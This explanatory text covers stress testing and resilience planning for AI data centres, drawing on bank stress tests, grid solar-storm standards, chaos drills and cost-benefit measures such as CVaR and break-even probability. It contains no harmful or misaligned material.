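In a stress test, planners choose one severe shock, such as the three-week power cut in the training example, and model the losses it would cause. If the losses exceed what the organisation could tolerate, they change the plan. In a reverse stress test, they start from the failure and search for events that could cause it. Bank supervisors have done the most to develop both methods, and have made some mistakes that other planners can learn from.

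### How supervisors test banks

In 2024 the US Federal Reserve tested 31 large banks against an imaginary recession in which unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell 36% and commercial property prices fell 40%. It calculated that the banks would lose about $685 billion. It compared their remaining capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, with a legal minimum of 4.5% of assets weighted by risk. The banks' combined ratio fell from 12.7% to 9.9%, and every bank stayed above the minimum. Even if a bank stays above the minimum, the more capital it loses in the test, the more it must hold afterwards.

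Critics say supervisors choose shocks that are too mild, and there is good evidence for this. The harsher scenario in the first big American test, in spring 2009, assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% that year, but it averaged 9.3%. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue package, up to €35 billion of it for its banks.

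A severe test can also use the wrong shock. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero during a deep recession. Rates rose above 4% within a year, which contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but passing it would have revealed little about the danger from rising rates.

Even a mild test can be useful if it leads to action. After the 2009 test, supervisors told ten American banks to raise a total of about $75 billion, and the government promised to provide any capital that investors would not, which helped to calm the markets. Supervisors also have a reason to be cautious, because publishing a list of failing banks could start a panic. AI operators can avoid this problem by testing their data centres privately, but managers who would have to pay for repairs may still prefer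 to test with a shock that the site will survive.

British regulators have required reverse stress tests since 2010. A firm must describe what would make its business unworkable and then find events that could cause that. This makes it harder to choose a shock that is too mild, but the firm can still find only causes it can imagine.

### The American standard for solar storms

American grid companies must run a stress test for solar storms under a mandatory standard known as TPL-007, set out in NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*. The shock is an electric field in the ground that the standard treats as a 1-in-100-year event. The benchmark starts from 8 volts per kilometre at a reference location and adjusts it for each utility:

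E = 8 × α × β

The factor β depends on how well the local ground conducts electricity. The factor α depends on λ, the distance from the magnetic equator in degrees. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) gives the formula α = 0.001e^(0.115λ), so α is about 1 at 60 degrees and about 0.31 at 50 degrees. A utility at 50 degrees, on ground like that of the reference location, therefore tests its grid against about 2.5 volts per kilometre.

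Planners must repeat the assessment at least every five years, for times of both high and low demand. Owners must check a transformer for overheating if the calculated current reaches 75 amps per phase. If the grid fails the test, the responsible company has a year to write a plan. Once the plan is written, it has two years to introduce measures such as new operating procedures and four years to install equipment. A weakness that appears just after one assessment could therefore last ten years without anyone breaking the rules, and AI operators may replace their chips twice in that time.

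The main dispute is over how local a shock the test should assume. The benchmark averages the field over a wide area, because a voltage collapse depends on conditions across a region. But a narrow peak can overheat a single transformer. In 2016 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC, which it oversees, to stop relying only on averaged data. NERC added a second test that starts from 12 volts per kilometre and requires a heating check at 85 amps. Utilities' trade associations wanted no further rules on local peaks until the industry had more experience with region-wide effects, but the current standard requires a corrective plan if the grid fails either test.

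The harder test may still be too mild for some places. At 55 degrees, roughly the magnetic latitude of Maine, the test field is about 6.7 volts per kilometre before the adjustment for local ground. Scientists have calculated a peak over three times as high, 22.79 volts per kilometre, for one site in Maine in 1989. Jeffrey Love questioned the industry's preparations in a USGS statement. The statement does not name the standard, and it puts the worst-case disruption at days or weeks, so it does not support forecasts of a year without power.

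Recent experience is mildly encouraging. Huey's *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, an article from the body that enforces grid standards in Texas, reports that the North American grid stayed stable during the May 2024 geomagnetic storm, although some equipment tripped, including filters on a 345-kilovolt line in western Canada. But the voltage study that TPL-007 requires covers steady conditions, so it would not reproduce a rapid series of protective trips like Quebec's in 1989.

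A grid can also pass the test while some customers lose power, because the standard lets utilities disconnect them to prevent a collapse. A data-centre operator should therefore ask its utility how much current the test predicts at the site's substation, and whether the site is on the list for disconnection.

### Drills on running systems

A calculation can miss faults that nobody put into the model. Drills find some of these by breaking part of the real system. Around 2010, Netflix began using a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. If customers noticed a disruption, the engineers had found a service that could not survive the loss of one server.

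Netflix later practised moving its users out of an entire Amazon cloud region. In September 2015 a fault in Amazon's DynamoDB database disrupted the us-east-1 region, as another would in 2025. Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited its drills. The drills worked partly because Netflix already paid for enough capacity in other regions.

Google has run company-wide disaster tests since 2006, and some of the most useful findings have been about people. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described a drill in which a data centre on backup power needed more diesel. Staff couldn't find out who was allowed to approve the emergency purchase, a problem that inspecting the generators would not have revealed. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

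Drills seldom simulate events as severe as the worst ones. Facebook had practised for the loss of a whole region, but in October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected all its data centres from each other and from the internet for about six hours. The company said it had never simulated the loss of its entire internal network, but that its regional drills had helped engineers restore services without a second collapse.

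Companies have good reasons to limit their drills. Engineers can end a drill that disconnects a region by reversing the command, but they can't undo the destruction of a transformer. Drills also usually take place when other companies are working normally, so a drill by one company would not reproduce the competition for servers that AWS customers faced when they moved after the first drone strike in the UAE. And few AI developers have a second large cluster sitting idle that could take over a training run.

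Smaller drills can still test much of the plan. Large training runs restart often, so engineers get plenty of practice restarting them on the same site. They get less practice restoring a copy from another region onto different machines. At $3 per chip per hour, using 1,000 chips for a day would cost $72,000. That would be enough to load the saved state of a trillion-parameter model, run a few steps and check the results.

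### Rules for banks and their AI suppliers

Some customers of AI companies already have to run such tests. British banks and insurers must identify their important services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the maximum acceptable disruption. They must show they can stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that these rules already cover any AI system that supports an important service, and notes that the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators, agrees. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025.

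Regulators can also supervise some suppliers directly. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system. Under rules published in November 2024, designated suppliers must test their services and report serious incidents. European authorities named their first 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

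Impact tolerances work best for visible outages. But a model can also keep answering on time while its answers get worse, perhaps because its supplier has changed it or because the bank has started serving a different kind of customer. *The AI Resilience Gap* therefore proposes that tolerances cover wrong answers as well as downtime. It also proposes that firms classify each AI system by how important it is and how easily they could do without it.

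The most useful part of the proposal concerns backups that are still in the plan but no longer available. A bank might dismantle its old fraud-detection rules after replacing them with an AI model, or cut its call-centre staff after introducing a chatbot. Its plan may still rely on people taking over, but too few people who can do the work may remain. The proposal is untested and its examples are invented, but a bank could cheaply check whether its backup works by switching off the model for an afternoon.

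These rules do little to protect the AI systems themselves. A bank can comply by returning to manual work, even if the model's data centre takes a year to recover. The rules also don't cover training runs, whose loss wouldn't interrupt service to customers.

### A reverse stress test for one campus

In this example, the same 100-megawatt campus is on day 40 of a 90-day training run. The figures below are invented. The team defines failure as losing a month, either because the run stops for 30 days or because 30 days of finished work are lost. It then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would cause the failure.

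The team saves the run every hour on the campus and once a day in another region, and deletes copies after seven days. A fire at the campus would destroy at most a day's work. But one stolen password that works in both places would let an attacker delete every copy. Data corruption that nobody noticed for eight days would also leave the team without a clean copy, because every remaining copy would contain it.

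Weekly copies kept for the whole run, under a separate password, would address both problems. Thirteen copies of 14 terabytes each take only 182 terabytes. If the team noticed corruption after ten days, it would lose at most 17 days of work.

Power is harder to protect. The site has two large transformers, each able to carry 60% of the load. Losing one for 30 days would delay the run by about 12 days, but a single fire or solar storm could ruin both. The earlier three-week power cut, plus a week to restart, adds up to a 28-day delay, two days short of what the team defines as a failure.

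The run could survive a halt in chip deliveries. It uses 50,000 accelerators, and the site has 1,000 spares. If ten accelerators fail for good each day, the spares will last 100 days, and the run has only 50 days left. A defect that disabled 5% of the chips would remove 2,500 at once, which is 1,500 more than the spares could replace. The run could still continue about 3% more slowly if its software can adapt to the smaller number of machines. The site uses only one model of cooling pump, and a flaw in that model could do more harm than a chip shortage.

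| What the campus loses | One event that is enough | A pair that is enough | A remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies | An attacker deletes them all with one password | A fire, weeks after the copying program stopped unnoticed | Separate passwords and regular restore drills |
| Power | A fire ruins both transformers | A three-week grid failure and damaged switchgear | Space between the transformers and an option on capacity elsewhere |
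| Spare parts | A design flaw stops every cooling pump | A bad batch of chips and a halt in deliveries, if the software cannot adapt | A second pump model and software that can use fewer chips |

The single events deserve attention first, because two events are much less likely to happen together unless they share a cause. An option on capacity elsewhere would help with the power supply and, together with the off-site copies, would also let the run continue after a pump failure or the loss of the whole campus.

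### Expected loss and the worst years

The reverse test identifies weaknesses but doesn't show how much to spend on fixing them. The usual starting point is expected loss, the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an operator has a 94% chance of losing nothing in a year, a 5% chance of a $100 million outage and a 1% chance of a $5 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 million plus $50 million, or $55 million.

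No single year looks like that average. Magableh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Power System Resilience Planning Under AI Data Center Demand Growth*, also use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst years:

CVaR = ζ + (1/(1 − α)) × Σ pₛ max(Qₛ − ζ, 0)

Here Qₛ is the loss in scenario s and pₛ is its probability. If α is 95%, the measure covers the worst 5% of years. The term ζ (zeta) is the value at risk, the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in at least 95% of years. In the example, ζ is $100 million. The disaster has a 1% chance, and its loss exceeds ζ by $4.9 billion, so CVaR is $100 million plus 20 × 1% × $4.9 billion, or $1.08 billion.

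Suppose that protection costs $20 million a year and would avert 60% of the $5 billion loss. It lowers the expected loss by $30 million and CVaR by $600 million, so it is worth buying on either measure. If the chance of disaster is only 0.5% and the chance of a year without loss is 94.5%, the expected saving falls to $15 million, which is less than the cost. The protection still lowers CVaR by $300 million. An operator who gives CVaR a weight of 2% and expected loss a weight of 98% would value the protection at $20.7 million and buy it.

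Some extra weight on the worst years is reasonable if a $5 billion loss would bankrupt the company. But no formula determines how much, and a manager who wants the protection can choose a weight that justifies it. CVaR also depends on the same uncertain probabilities as expected loss. Magableh and colleagues address this by letting each probability vary within a range and choosing the plan that does best under the worst probabilities in those ranges. They tested the method only on a small simulated network with 25 scenarios. If experts disagreed widely about a hazard, the method would base the budget on the most alarming estimate.

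### The break-even probability

It is often easier to turn the calculation around and ask how likely the disaster must be for the protection to pay:

break-even probability = yearly cost / (share of loss averted × loss)

For the same protection, the break-even chance is $20 million divided by 0.6 × $5 billion, or 0.67% a year, about 1 in 150. The operator needs to judge only whether the true chance is above or below that. Two experts who estimate 1% and 3% should both recommend buying, and two who estimate 0.05% and 0.5% should both recommend against it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. This question also avoids asking people for a range, which they tend to make too narrow.

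More research is valuable only if it could change the decision. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.3%. The average is 0.8%, so buying protection saves a net $4 million a year on average. An operator who knew the true chance would buy protection only if it were 1.3%, for an average net saving of $9.5 million a year. Knowing the answer is therefore worth up to the difference, $5.5 million a year.

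Solar storms alone probably would not justify this protection. If the chance of an 1859-class storm is 3% a decade, or about 0.3% a year, the protection would not pay for itself even if every such storm caused the full loss. If the chance is 12% a decade, just over half of these storms would have to cause the full loss for the protection to pay for itself.

But an off-site copy and an option on spare capacity also help against other events. In this invented example, each event would cost $5 billion:

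| Event | Chance in a year | Share of loss averted | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm ruins the transformers | 0.1% | 60% | $3 million |
| Long grid failure from another cause | 0.2% | 60% | $6 million |
| Cyber-attack disables the campus | 0.3% | 40% | $6 million |
| Fire or physical attack | 0.25% | 60% | $7.5 million |
| All four | | | $22.5 million |

The four hazards together justify spending the $20 million, although none does on its own. If a different department assessed each hazard, all four might recommend buying nothing, and each would be right about its own hazard. The total saving is also less sensitive to an error in any one probability. If the solar storm had no chance of happening, the saving would be $19.5 million, just below the cost.

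### What protection costs on a real grid

In *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions*, Oughton, Renton and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of protecting New Zealand's grid with the economic losses it would avert in an extreme solar storm. Their cheapest measure is a plan for switching off selected lines. The next adds islanding, in which part of the grid separates from the rest and runs on its own. The larger packages add devices that keep the storm's currents out of transformers.

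The study reports benefits of 7 to 330 times the cost, but these ratios assume that the storm happens. Each package breaks even if the chance of the storm during its useful life is 1 divided by its ratio.

| Package | Cost in NZ$ | Benefit divided by cost, if the storm happens | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plan | 250,000 | 28–55 | 1.8–3.5% |
| Switching and islanding | 500,000 | 181–330 | 0.3–0.6% |
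| With 12 blocking devices | 24.75 million | 16.5–34.4 | 2.9–6.1% |
| With 34 blocking devices | 68.75 million | 7.3–14.6 | 6.8–13.7% |

The combined switching and islanding plan looks well worth its cost even if such a storm is quite unlikely. The costs mostly cover a few weeks of engineers' time to write the plans, so years of updating and practice would add to them. When the grid operator used switching in the May 2024 storm, the highest current it recorded was 113 amps. Models suggest the current would have reached at least 200 amps without the plan.

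The ratios make the largest package look better than it is. Going from 12 devices to 34 costs another NZ$44 million and averts roughly NZ$90 million to NZ$150 million more in losses. The extra spending breaks even only if the chance of the storm is about 30% to 50%. An operator should judge each addition by what it adds to the next-cheapest plan, because a package's overall ratio can be high even when its last measure is poor value. The study leaves out some losses, such as damage to an aluminium smelter whose metal would solidify after about four hours without power, but the cheap islanding plan is already meant to protect the smelter.

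Assumptions about repair time can matter even more. Verma and colleagues estimate that their best plan for disconnecting substations in Virginia would cost $204,000 each time and avert up to $9.69 million of losses a day. They assume that a ruined transformer takes a year to replace, so they multiply the daily saving by 365. The maximum benefit is then about 17,000 times the cost. If operators could restore supply by another route within a week, the maximum would fall to about 330 times the cost. That is still an excellent return in a storm that would have destroyed transformers, but the operator would also pay for every false alarm.

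### Comparing solar storms with other hazards

A company with a limited budget also needs to know whether to spend more on protection against solar storms than against floods or ice. In *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network*, Bor, Oughton and colleagues (2026) applied one economic model to ten hazards across more than 10,000 American substations. They report the output lost on each day of an outage. Because some events are rarer than others, the last column of the table multiplies each daily loss by the event's yearly chance, as if every outage lasted one day.

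| Hazard | Event modelled | People affected | Output lost per day | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing rain with wind | 50-year | 237 million | $85.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Tornado | Strikes recorded over 29 years | 13.8 million | $4.9 billion | $170 million |
| River flood | 100-year | 10.0 million | $3.6 billion | $36 million |
| Tropical cyclone wind | 100-year | 4.5 million | $1.6 billion | $16 million |
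| Solar storm | 100-year | 4.1 million | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Earthquake | 475-year, as labelled | 8.4 million | $3.0 billion | $6 million |

Like the earlier solar-storm model, this one exposes every site to its own extreme at the same time, so its daily losses are a poor guide to the losses from any single event. The yearly average is not distorted in the same way, because it is the sum of the sites' average losses whether or not they are hit together.

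The freezing-rain figure is not credible as a forecast. The data give one severity for each state, so the model counts thousands of substations as damaged wherever a state falls in the worst class. In the model, about 237 million people lose power, while Winter Storm Fern cut power to just over a million homes and businesses. Bor and colleagues call the figure an upper bound. The study also labels the earthquake inconsistently, describing a 475-year event as having a 2% chance in 50 years. That chance corresponds to an event about every 2,475 years, and using that interval would lower the yearly average to about $1 million.

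The ranking by Bor and colleagues changes when it accounts for each event's yearly chance, although they consider it robust. Earthquakes cause twice the daily loss of the 100-year solar storm but less than half its average yearly loss. Repair times, which the study leaves out, could change the order again. If tornado outages lasted three days and solar-storm outages 30, their average yearly losses would be nearly equal, at about $510 million for tornadoes and $450 million for solar storms.

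Floods and tornadoes therefore deserve at least as much attention as solar storms in most of the country, and ice probably does too. But a national ranking is a weak guide for a single campus. Planners can ignore river floods at a site on high ground, and they have more reason to worry about solar storms at a site on resistive rock in Virginia than at most other sites.

### When tiny probabilities seem to justify anything

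The break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows. If the $20 million protection averted 60% of a $5 trillion loss, it would break even if the chance of that loss were 1 in 150,000 a year. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, so anyone could justify the expense by describing a large enough catastrophe. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands a few dollars and threatens harm so vast that even a minuscule chance he is telling the truth seems to justify paying.

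One simple response is to ignore every risk below some cut-off, such as 1 in 100,000 a year. The cut-off should apply to the total probability of an outcome across all its causes. Otherwise, the result depends on how finely a planner divides the causes. If the planner split a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing a campus into 20 separate causes of 1 in 200,000 each, the planner would ignore all of them.

Another response is that larger disasters are usually less likely, because more has to go wrong. This limits the expected loss only if the probability falls fast enough as losses grow. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss and CVaR are both infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar problem for climate policy in 2009. Critics replied that real losses have a limit. That is certainly true for a company, whose owners cannot lose more than it is worth.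 The limit helps a government less, because it has to consider losses to everyone.

Another problem with the argument is that it supports protection against any catastrophe someone can describe, including a storm or a war, so a planner with $20 million cannot use it to choose among them. The planner still has to compare what each measure would achieve, and that comparison favors hazards with some historical record over those supported only by a story.

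None of this is a strong objection to the $20 million measure in the example. Its break-even chance is 1 in 150 a year. The average American home has a lower chance, about 1 in 400 a year, of a fire serious enough for the fire brigade to attend, and most homeowners insure against that.
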